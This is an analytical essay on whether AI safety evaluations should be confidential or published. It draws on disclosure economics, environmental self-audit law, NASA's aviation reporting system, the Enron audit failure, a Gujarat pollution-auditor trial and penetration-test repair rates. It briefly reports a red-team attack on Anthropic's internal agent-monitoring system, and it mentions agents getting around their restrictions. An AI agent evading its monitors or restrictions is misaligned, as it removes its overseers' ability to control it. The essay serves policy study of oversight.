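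Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the argument to dangerous products. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, and the cost differs between firms. Consumers pay less for a product they expect to hurt them.

Suppose half the products are harmless and half cause harm of 8. If consumers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and production is free, a firm's profit is 25 when consumers know the product is harmless, 1 when they know it is harmful and 9 when they expect the average harm of 4. If the firm must publish test results, it earns an average of 13 by testing and 9 by not testing, so the test is worth 4 to the firm.

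If the firm may hide a bad result, and consumers treat a silent firm as average, it earns 25 after a good result and 9 after a bad one. That averages 17, which is 8 more than the 9 it would earn without testing. The test is worth even more if consumers are suspicious of silent firms. If two-thirds of firms test, the silent ones cause average harm of 6 and earn 4 each. A firm that tests then earns 14.5 on average, so the test is worth 10.5. A firm whose test costs 6 will therefore run it only if it may hide the result.

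The extra tests help society when they reveal that a product is harmless, because some people who would have avoided it now buy it. But consumers keep buying harmful products from silent firms, and they avoid some firms that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which one is.

Liability can remove the problem if firms must compensate every victim, no matter how careful the firms were. Consumers then need not worry about the risk, and the two rules have the same effect. If customers can also reduce the harm by taking care, such a firm wants to publish bad news, because it pays for the harm their carelessness causes. The problem returns under a negligence rule, where a careful firm pays nothing.

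### When the developer can repair the flaw

The firm in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis chooses its precautions before it learns the risk, and the people harmed are its customers. An AI developer, by contrast, can repair a model after a test, and much of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers. Both differences appear in the earlier example, where a model has a 0.2 chance of a flaw that would cost its developer 10 and other people 90.

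Let the test cost 0.5. Without it, the developer expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2. If a repair costs 5 and the result stays private, testing costs the developer 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so it tests. Society gains 18.5 after paying for the test, with 18 going to outsiders and 0.5 to the developer.

The developer gains so little from testing that publication can easily lead it to stop. Suppose it loses *R* in reputation when news of the flaw gets out, even after a repair. Its expected loss with testing is then 0.5 + 0.2 × (5 + *R*), which exceeds the expected loss of 2 without testing once *R* is above 2.5. If a clean result earns nothing, the developer then stops testing, and outsiders lose protection worth 18.

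A reward for good news has the opposite effect. If a clean result earns the developer *G* in extra sales, the developer will accept any *R* below 2.5 + 4*G*, because clean results are four times as likely as bad ones. If *G* is 1, the limit rises from 2.5 to 6.5.

If the repair costs 20, the developer never pays for a private test, because it would not repair a flaw even if the test found one. Publication can give it a reason to test. A developer that must publish will repair any flaw it finds, since leaving a published flaw in place costs it 40. Ignoring any loss of reputation after the repair, the expected cost of testing is 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.8*G*, where *G* is what the developer earns from a clean result. This is less than 2, the expected cost of not testing, if *G* is more than 3.125.

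Developers often have a third option: publish clean results and hide bad ones. Testing then costs 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.8*G*, and the developer tests if a clean result earns more than 0.625, but it still repairs nothing. For any *G* between 0.625 and 3.125, the developer tests if it can hide bad results but not if it must publish them, and the flaw survives under both rules. Judging the rules by the number of tests would therefore favour letting developers hide bad results, even though this prevents no harm.

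A duty to test changes the comparison because the developer can no longer avoid a bad report by not testing. The table shows the total value to society, minus the cost of the test, when *R* is 4 and a clean result earns nothing. It counts the developer's lost reputation as a gain for competitors.

| Rule | Repair costs 5 | Repair costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional test, private result | Tests and repairs: 18.5 | No test: 0 |
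| Optional test, published result | No test: 0 | No test: 0 |
| Compulsory test, private result | Tests and repairs: 18.5 | Tests, leaves the flaw: −0.5 |
| Compulsory test, published result | Tests and repairs: 18.5 | Tests and repairs: 15.5 |

The case for confidentiality depends on the first column and on the developer being free to refuse the test. Once the test is compulsory, confidentiality adds nothing in the first column and makes the test useless in the second. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them publish what they find.

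Governments cannot set testing requirements perfectly, because they know less than the firms. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test for a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

A developer that does not want to find a flaw can satisfy a loosely written duty to test by using a weak test. If the repair costs 20 and the test catches the flaw only one time in ten, the finding is worth 1.6 instead of 16, before subtracting the cost of the test. DeMarzo and colleagues find that even without a duty, sellers who choose their own pass-or-fail test pick one that is too easy to pass. A minimum standard for the test makes the results more informative. For AI, a legal duty would therefore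 need to specify how hard the assessor must try to make the model misbehave, and someone would have to revise it as models change.

### What the company already suspects

Matthews, Postlewaite and Shavell assumed that the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer. An AI developer usually knows much more. Its engineers have watched the model in training and can guess which tests it will fail.

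*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) examines how this affects Shavell's result. In its example, a homeowner suspects, after ten years in the house, that there is water under the foundations, and a surveyor could find out. If the owner must pass on the surveyor's report, the owner has a reason not to hire one, because without a report buyers will price the house like any other unsurveyed house. The duty to disclose therefore deters the owners with the most reason to look, while owners of sounder houses hire surveyors unnecessarily to set their houses apart.

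In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, an owner who may hide the report investigates more often, but a duty to disclose is still better than voluntary disclosure because a buyer who never hears the bad news cannot act on it. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the owner can make repairs before the sale. A developer that fixes a model before release is in this position, so the result supports private testing where the developer's own losses from a flaw would be large enough to make it fix the flaw.

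Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the contract is signed. This encourages more investigation than requiring disclosure before the sale, but less than letting the seller stay silent permanently. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a report published some months after release, when customers would already have been exposed to any problems it described.

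A right to silence is also fragile, because a buyer can ask whether the seller has investigated and received bad news. If the law requires a truthful answer, disclosure becomes compulsory. A hospital could ask an AI developer the same question before signing a contract.

Companies can avoid recording problems as well as avoid looking for them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that unless the law requires documentation and someone outside the company examines it, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger, because an opposing lawyer can use them to persuade a judge or jury. An engineer who mentions a worry in conversation leaves less evidence than one who writes a report. Keeping such reports confidential does not remove this risk, since a court may still order the company to hand them over.

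Testing itself can carry legal risks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out that an assessor who gets a model to infer nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties under American law. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug may require making the drug. An assessor running such tests needs a legal exemption, which a confidentiality agreement with the developer cannot provide.

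*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) accepts the trade-off the economists describe. Developers may fear that embedded assessors will uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. Less disclosure may make them more willing to host assessors, but it removes public pressure to fix what the assessors find. The paper nevertheless recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right to redact.

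They also recommend that assessments run continuously, which would make deliberate ignorance harder. A developer that can approve or refuse each test separately can avoid the ones it expects to fail. It gives up much of that choice if it admits assessors for a year and grants them whatever access they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse.

Private access can turn up new problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic agreed to the test voluntarily. It is unknown whether the company would have agreed under stricter publication terms, and nobody has compared AI companies' willingness to test under different rules.

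### Environmental self-audits

American environmental law provides a better record. Pollution rules are complicated, and a factory's own staff can often find violations more cheaply than government inspectors can. But Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) observe in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that fear too often deters firms from auditing themselves. The findings can reach regulators and opposing lawyers through whistleblowers, subpoenas and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. In a well-known example, the brewer Coors examined its own emissions in Colorado and got into trouble with the state over what it found.

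Several states responded by creating an audit privilege, which encourages firms to audit themselves by keeping the audit documents out of discovery and out of court. Some states considered or added immunity from penalties for firms that reported and corrected their violations. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead offered leniency on the condition that firms disclose and correct what they find. Stafford explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that the EPA's 1995 Audit Policy reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a facility discovers through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days.

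Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, analyse the choice between such remedies. A firm needs one incentive to look for violations and another to correct them, and they show that the conventional remedies do not provide both. They propose making the fine depend on how hard the firm investigated.

The AI example shows how this might work. Let *R* be the fine for a flaw that the developer found and repaired. The developer will not test if *R* is above 2.5. With an added penalty of 10 for a developer that never tested and whose flaw then causes harm, not testing costs it 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and it will test as long as *R* is below 12.5. The regulator does not have to keep anything secret, but it must be able to tell a serious search from a token one.

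The most direct evidence on secrecy comes from Guerrero and Innes, who compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. Audit privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity raised pollution, because firms that expected no penalty had less reason to prevent violations. Stafford found that the EPA's and the states' policies improved compliance at facilities that handle hazardous waste.

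This supports confidentiality, but the privilege covered only the audit paperwork. Inspectors could still visit the factory and measure its pollution. A federal law of 1986 also led to a public inventory of toxic releases, which Dranove and Jin list among the main American disclosure rules. A firm therefore could not easily hide its pollution by keeping its audit private. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure the behaviour of a model that a developer uses only internally.

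Companies also seem to have disclosed mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations firms reported under the Audit Policy were minor compared with those the EPA's own audits uncovered. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that the authorities had caught. The companies that used the policy were larger and tended to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious breaches of emission limits or permits. Self-audits may mainly turn up paperwork errors because these are common. Companies may also have repaired the serious problems quietly or left them alone, and the cases do not show which.

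Researchers disagree about whether enforcement prompts firms to disclose their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after recent enforcement. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. If Short and Toffel are right, a promise of leniency works best when a company believes someone else may find the problem first. Short also found that firms that promise the EPA they will police themselves comply better only under certain conditions, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*.

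### Confidential reports in aviation

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

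The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began to receive the reports instead, through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report hazards and errors to it. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details, and they then remove the name and anything else that could identify the people involved.

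The FAA may not use a report to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the previous five years.

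NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a searchable database, so anyone can read what went wrong without learning who did it. It also discusses some of the reports in a monthly newsletter and sends alerts to organisations that can correct a hazard.

Accidents are handled separately from confidential reports, so nobody can use such a report to hide a crash. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates and publishes its findings, and the airline cannot keep its name out of them.

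The example of aviation supports confidential reporting more than confidential testing. A pilot who has descended too low already knows it and only has to decide whether to tell anyone, but a developer can avoid learning about a flaw by not running the test that would reveal it. The closest equivalent to the pilot in an AI company is an engineer who sees an agent get around its restrictions, and the case for an anonymous reporting channel is strongest for incidents like that.

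### How private AI evaluations compare

A private evaluation of an AI model usually goes to the developer, much as the report of the near miss over Virginia went to United. The developer can repair its own model, but its rivals may have the same flaw and not learn about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found in 2024 that the American government had no clear office to receive voluntary reports about what AI models could do. In its pilot, METR came closer to NASA's role, because it could not punish the four companies and wrote one public report on all of them.

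Anonymity is harder to provide with so few AI developers. NASA can hide one crew among many thousands, but a description of an unusual incident at a frontier AI company may identify the company. AI assessments have instead tended to disclose which company was studied and keep what the assessor saw confidential, as with METR's study of Anthropic.

Contracts also give an AI company less protection than the FAA gives a pilot. A confidentiality clause binds the assessor, but it does not stop a regulator from imposing a penalty or a court from demanding the report. This is why companies that suffer data breaches try to bring their investigations under legal privilege. A developer may therefore still prefer not to know about its problems. Confidentiality also lacks the EPA's condition that the company correct the problem within 60 days. Charnock and colleagues propose a weaker substitute, in which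 the developer publishes a plan for the recommendations it accepts and reports its progress.

The separate duty to report serious harm is only partly in place. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and Illinois has added a requirement that large developers undergo a yearly independent audit. However, governments receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong, and a developer that does not monitor its internal agents closely may never notice an incident it should report.

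Individual employees at AI companies compare worst with their counterparts in aviation. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no whistleblower protection for AI companies' staff or contracted assessors, many of whom had signed non-disclosure agreements. California's 2025 law protects some employees. But an OpenAI employee needs the company's approval to discuss anything of substance with Apollo in private, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without telling the airline.

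## How payment and outside readers affect honest reporting

A test helps outsiders only if the assessor reports the findings. In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Researchers still use this definition, which refers to the market's judgement because investors cannot watch an auditor at work. Discovery depends on skill, effort and access, while reporting depends mainly on independence, meaning the auditor's willingness and freedom to reveal what the client would rather keep quiet.

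Outsiders hear of a flaw only if the assessor both finds it and reports it, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose an assessor finds half of all serious flaws and reports a tenth of those it finds. Outsiders then hear of 5 serious flaws in every 100. They would hear of 10 if better tools let the assessor find every flaw, and 45 if it kept its old tools but reported nine-tenths of what it found. In the earlier example of a flaw that costs 20 to repair, a perfect test with a published result was worth 16 on average. The assessor's work in these three cases would be worth 0.8, 1.6 and 7.2.

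Contracts can also make reporting less likely. If an assessor would report every finding but the developer approves only a third of them, outsiders learn no more than they would from an assessor who hides two-thirds. Discovery and reporting also affect each other, since an auditor who doesn't intend to report a problem has little reason to look for one.

### How fees could buy silence

Suppose an audit firm makes a yearly profit of 2 from auditing a client and 3 from consulting for it. If the firm reports a serious breach, it has an even chance of losing the client. If it hides the breach, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone exposes it, which would cost the firm 20 in lawsuits and lost business, so hiding costs 2 on average. Without the consulting contract, reporting costs only 1 on average, so the firm reports. With the contract, reporting costs 2.5 on average, so a firm that cares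 only about money stays silent.

A larger audit fee would have the same effect, but consulting has two further disadvantages. First, an American listed company must announce a change of auditor, which invites awkward questions, but it can cut the auditor's consulting work without a separate announcement. Outsiders will see only a lower figure when the company next publishes its fees. Second, a firm that designed a client's accounting system may later have to judge its own work.

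DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more trustworthy because they have more to lose. A firm with a thousand clients that lies for one of them risks losing the fees from the other 999.

Outside readers can punish an auditor that misled them, but they also give the client a reason to press the auditor to hide the breach. A manager who commissions private advice usually wants to hear the truth, because no investor or regulator will act on it.

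### Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. For 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The U.S. Senate's 2002 report on Enron's board criticised the directors for letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work while also serving as the outside auditor.

Much of the trouble came from transactions called the Raptors. Enron claimed that agreements with separate entities protected it against losses on its investments. But those entities' main assets were Enron's own shares and contracts to obtain them, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. With Andersen's agreement, it used the Raptors to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its reported earnings in a single year. In October 2001, after Andersen decided that an accounting method it had supported broke the rules, Enron ended the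 arrangement and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen was good at discovering the problem at Enron but bad at reporting it. Andersen had seen warning signs long before investors did, but directors told Senate investigators that nobody had informed them of its repeated concerns about the Raptors. In February 2001, Andersen's staff met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that the risks were manageable, according to Fox News (2015).

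Having public readers and telling the board about its fees did not keep Andersen honest. It addressed its audit opinions to investors. The board's audit committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year, and the exhibits from a U.S. Senate hearing include a summary of fees that Andersen presented to the committee in May 2000.

None of this proves that consulting fees caused the failure. The Congressional Research Service (2002) left open whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. Enron brought in less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning the firm should have been willing to lose the client to protect its reputation. But the partner in charge of a large account may still depend on it.

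Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The act bans a listed company's auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, doing actuarial work or running its internal audit. The auditor also can't serve as the company's manager, recruiter, broker, investment adviser or lawyer, but can give tax advice if the audit committee approves. The act made that committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also created a body that inspects audit firms and keeps part of its findings confidential.

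The company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, recommended requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

### What the fee studies found

Since February 2001 the SEC has made companies publish what they pay their auditors for audits and for other work. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the first of these disclosures, from more than 3,000 companies, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002). They looked for signs that managers had manipulated reported profits, such as profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, or large discretionary accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment, and the discretionary part is what a statistical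 model of normal business cannot explain.

Companies with higher non-audit fees showed more of both signs, and companies with higher audit fees showed less. *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the shares of companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees tended to do worse than those of their peers on the day the fees were disclosed. The researchers called this only "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for a riskier audit.

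Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) examined disclosures from the same period, again for about 3,000 companies, and argued that the result depended on the method. A company doing unusually well or badly tends to have unusual accruals even if its managers are honest, and it may also buy more consulting. Once they adjusted for performance, they found no systematic link between consulting fees and accruals that raised profits. They also found no link between consulting fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

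Other researchers used measures that need no model of normal accruals. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared detailed fees for 1995 to 2000 at 382 companies that had to correct their published accounts and 443 similar companies that had made no corrections. Corrections were not significantly more common where the auditor had designed the financial information systems or done internal audit work, both of which Congress later banned. They were less common where the auditor gave tax advice, but somewhat more common where companies had paid their auditor for other, unspecified services.

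DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked directly at what auditors reported. An auditor should warn readers when a company may not survive, which is among the least welcome things an auditor can publish. Auditors with high consulting fees were no less likely to give this warning.

Palmrose, one author of the restatement study, had taken a side in the policy debate. She held a professorship named after the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and had co-written an article for the Cato Institute that called the SEC's earlier independence rule a failure of the regulatory process. She objected that the SEC was using fee disclosure to suggest that large non-audit fees alone showed a lack of independence. Her position is a reason to read the study carefully, though other researchers reached similar results with different data.

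A more serious weakness of the restatement measure is that companies correct their accounts only after someone finds the error, so the data omit cases where an auditor successfully protected a client. All these studies also compare companies that chose for themselves how much consulting to buy.

Supporters of combined services argue that consulting teaches an auditor about the client, as when a firm that prepares the tax returns sees where the income comes from. Suppose consulting raises the probability of discovering a breach from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowers the probability of reporting it from 0.9 to 0.7. Audit quality, the product of the two, then rises from 0.45 to 0.49. If the probability of reporting falls to 0.6 instead, quality drops to 0.42. An average effect close to zero could therefore mean that consulting does nothing, or that large gains in discovery and large losses in reporting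 offset each other.

The evidence does not support the claim that consulting usually corrupts an audit. It is less informative about the rare client that pays exceptionally large fees, because a few cases like Enron would barely affect an average over 3,000 companies.

### The trial in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much clearer evidence about payment. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The auditor visits three times and sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off.

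The rules already limited how long an auditor could serve one factory, and dishonest auditors could lose their licences. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, which changed the audit system for a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 473 factories. In the reformed group, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on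 accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated measurements in both groups. The difference was clearest for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73 percent of factories were just below the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. The engineers found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

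| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |
| Violations that auditors reported (rough estimate) | 35% | 86% |

The last row gives the results in DeAngelo's terms. In the ordinary group, about 44 percent of readings were actually above the limit, but auditors reported only about 15.5 percent of readings as above it, or 35 of every 100 violations. In the reformed group, the figures were 38.5 and 33 percent, or 86 of every 100. This estimate assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. It also combines discovery with reporting, because an auditor who never took a sample had found no violation to report.

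In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. That difference is hard to reconcile with the view of the psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial, at least for misreporting this crude.

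About six months after the last audits, emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

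The number of legal readings barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. Truthful reports changed behaviour where it was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

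All the reports in the trial went to the regulator rather than the public, so the trial separates independence from publicity, which many debates about auditing conflate. The ordinary auditors reported to a regulator with severe powers and still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. The reformed auditors reported to the same regulator, and their reports were far more accurate. An auditor can thus become more honest without publication, provided that the company no longer controls the auditor's pay and someone checks the auditor's work. The trial does not show what publication would have added.

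The experiment also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, since the researchers introduced the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still report falsely. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at about $7,300, but these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

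Credit ratings provide similar, though weaker, evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### What AI assessors receive

AI assessors have tried to avoid the problem by refusing fees. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), and Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of what they find, so the money doesn't depend on a particular result, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to a similar change, charging for their work upfront, but the companies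 that wanted ratings still chose the agency.

Working without a fee can make problems harder to find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a tester who wanted to find out whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An unpaid assessor that cannot raise this money from donors or governments has to skip the test.

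Free computing is a gift to an assessor, though a smaller one than a fee, because the assessor cannot pay salaries with credits and could buy the same computing elsewhere if it had the money. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes an earlier version of METR's homepage, which acknowledged that AI companies had given METR non-public access and "provided compute credits to support evaluation research". Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models during the study of its research pace.

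An outside assessor such as METR cannot get access to an unreleased model or a company's training records from anyone but the company. In the earlier calculation, an unpaid assessor has no profit to lose by reporting a breach, but it can still lose the next assessment. DeAngelo's large audit firm could lose one client in a thousand with little harm, whereas METR's pilot covered four companies, so losing one would have removed a quarter of them. METR's account of its own restraint, including the high bar it set for contesting redactions, is consistent with this dependence, though its public criticism of Anthropic shows that dependence does not always lead to silence. METR also has little to offer besides its credibility, which one exposed cover-up could destroy.

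Researchers who study only public products face a milder form of the same dependence. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build products on) offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged it. The brief recommends a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research. This would help an assessor who has already found something but would not give anyone access to internal systems.

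Side business could become more important as consulting and technology firms enter the field. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing research groups too close to the leading AI companies, and that the alternatives under discussion include businesses that already evaluate AI for clients. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, is one of many such businesses. These firms depend less on any one developer for their survival, but one that also sells a developer security advice, or hopes to, would be in Andersen's position. The fee studies suggest that selling advice would not usually corrupt the firm's reports, and that the firm might learn something useful about the company from the work. But this market has very few clients, all enormous, so it resembles the exceptional case more than the average one.

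As an easy precaution, an assessment could publicly list the money, computing credits and other contracts the assessor had received from the company over the past few years, as American companies list their auditors' fees. Enron's audit committee saw its auditor's fees and did nothing, which suggests that people outside the company should see the list too.

Personal ties are harder to quantify. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to the work. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work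 for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

### Assigning assessors to AI companies

A version of the Gujarat reform for AI would go further. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign assessors and set their pay. A second team would repeat some of the work without warning. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they examine, and for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

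Random assignment works best when many assessors can do the same job. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms took standard measurements, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model for hidden misbehaviour. Assessors also need weeks to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases, as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. With so few candidates, preventing the developer from choosing its own assessor may matter more than making the choice random.

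Central payment would also leave assessors dependent on developers for access, unless developers had to admit the assessor they were assigned. Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit an audit, yet about three in ten did not file one in a given year. Most AI developers take part in assessments by choice. A White House official told Curi that the companies understood what the government's voluntary framework required and needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, objected that the companies' current efforts rest only on goodwill.

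Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores. A judgement, such as METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up, would be harder to check because no instrument can measure the true figure. Another team could still read the same records and say whether it would have reached the same conclusion. Developers would have to let a second assessor see the confidential evidence, but they would not have to publish anything.

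## Whether private security findings are repaired and shared

Even an honest finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. In the earlier example, a developer that privately learned of a flaw repaired it when the repair cost 5 but not when it cost 20. Computer security shows how real companies make this choice. Companies have paid for confidential reports of their own security flaws for decades, and some of the firms that provide these reports track how many flaws are repaired.

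### From scope to retest

A penetration test starts with a written agreement on its scope. The client lists the systems the testers may attack, the hours, the methods (whether they may send staff fraudulent emails, for instance) and the person to call if something breaks. The agreement also gives the testers permission, without which the attack would usually be a crime.

The testers then map the systems, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Suppose they find a forgotten login page that still accepts the manufacturer's default password. They log in, discover that the account can read the customer database, record proof of this and stop. They go this far because a weakness that looks trivial on its own may lead to something serious.

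The testers' report normally has a summary for managers and a technical part for engineers. The technical part rates each finding's severity, gives the steps to reproduce it and suggests a repair. The client decides what to repair and in what order. In a retest, the testers repeat the attack and mark the finding as resolved if the attack no longer works. But the client can skip the retest or leave its weakest system out of the scope.

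Security staff and engineers read the full report, and senior managers may see the summary. Outsiders rarely get more than a letter or certificate. Secrecy is justified at first because someone could use the report to break in. Repairing the flaw largely removes that reason, but companies also fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and may still fear them after the repair.

Customers do not press very hard to see the results. In a survey of 450 security professionals for Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, 75 percent of organisations ranked other companies' software among their top risks, yet 86 percent used suppliers' tools without proof of security testing (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*).

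### How many findings companies repair

The best recent figures on repairs also come from Cobalt. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. The typical organisation resolved 86 percent of its high-risk findings, but Cobalt's clients together resolved only 52 percent of all findings.

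Wade Baker, a co-founder of the institute, explains in Cobalt's *The State of Pentesting Report* how both figures can be right. If two companies each repair 9 of their 10 findings and a third repairs 45 of its 100, the typical company repairs 90 percent, but the three together repair 63 of 120, or about half. In Cobalt's data, most companies with hundreds or thousands of findings had repaired only some of them. Baker applies the figure of about half to high-risk findings, while the institute's summary applies it to findings of every severity, so differences in severity may explain part of the gap.

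Repair speed varies even more than completeness. The institute measures it by half-life, the time an organisation takes to resolve half of its high-risk findings. This is a better measure than average repair time, which leaves out flaws that are never repaired. The half-life was 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days among the slowest tenth. The median organisation took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, although many aimed for 7, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*.

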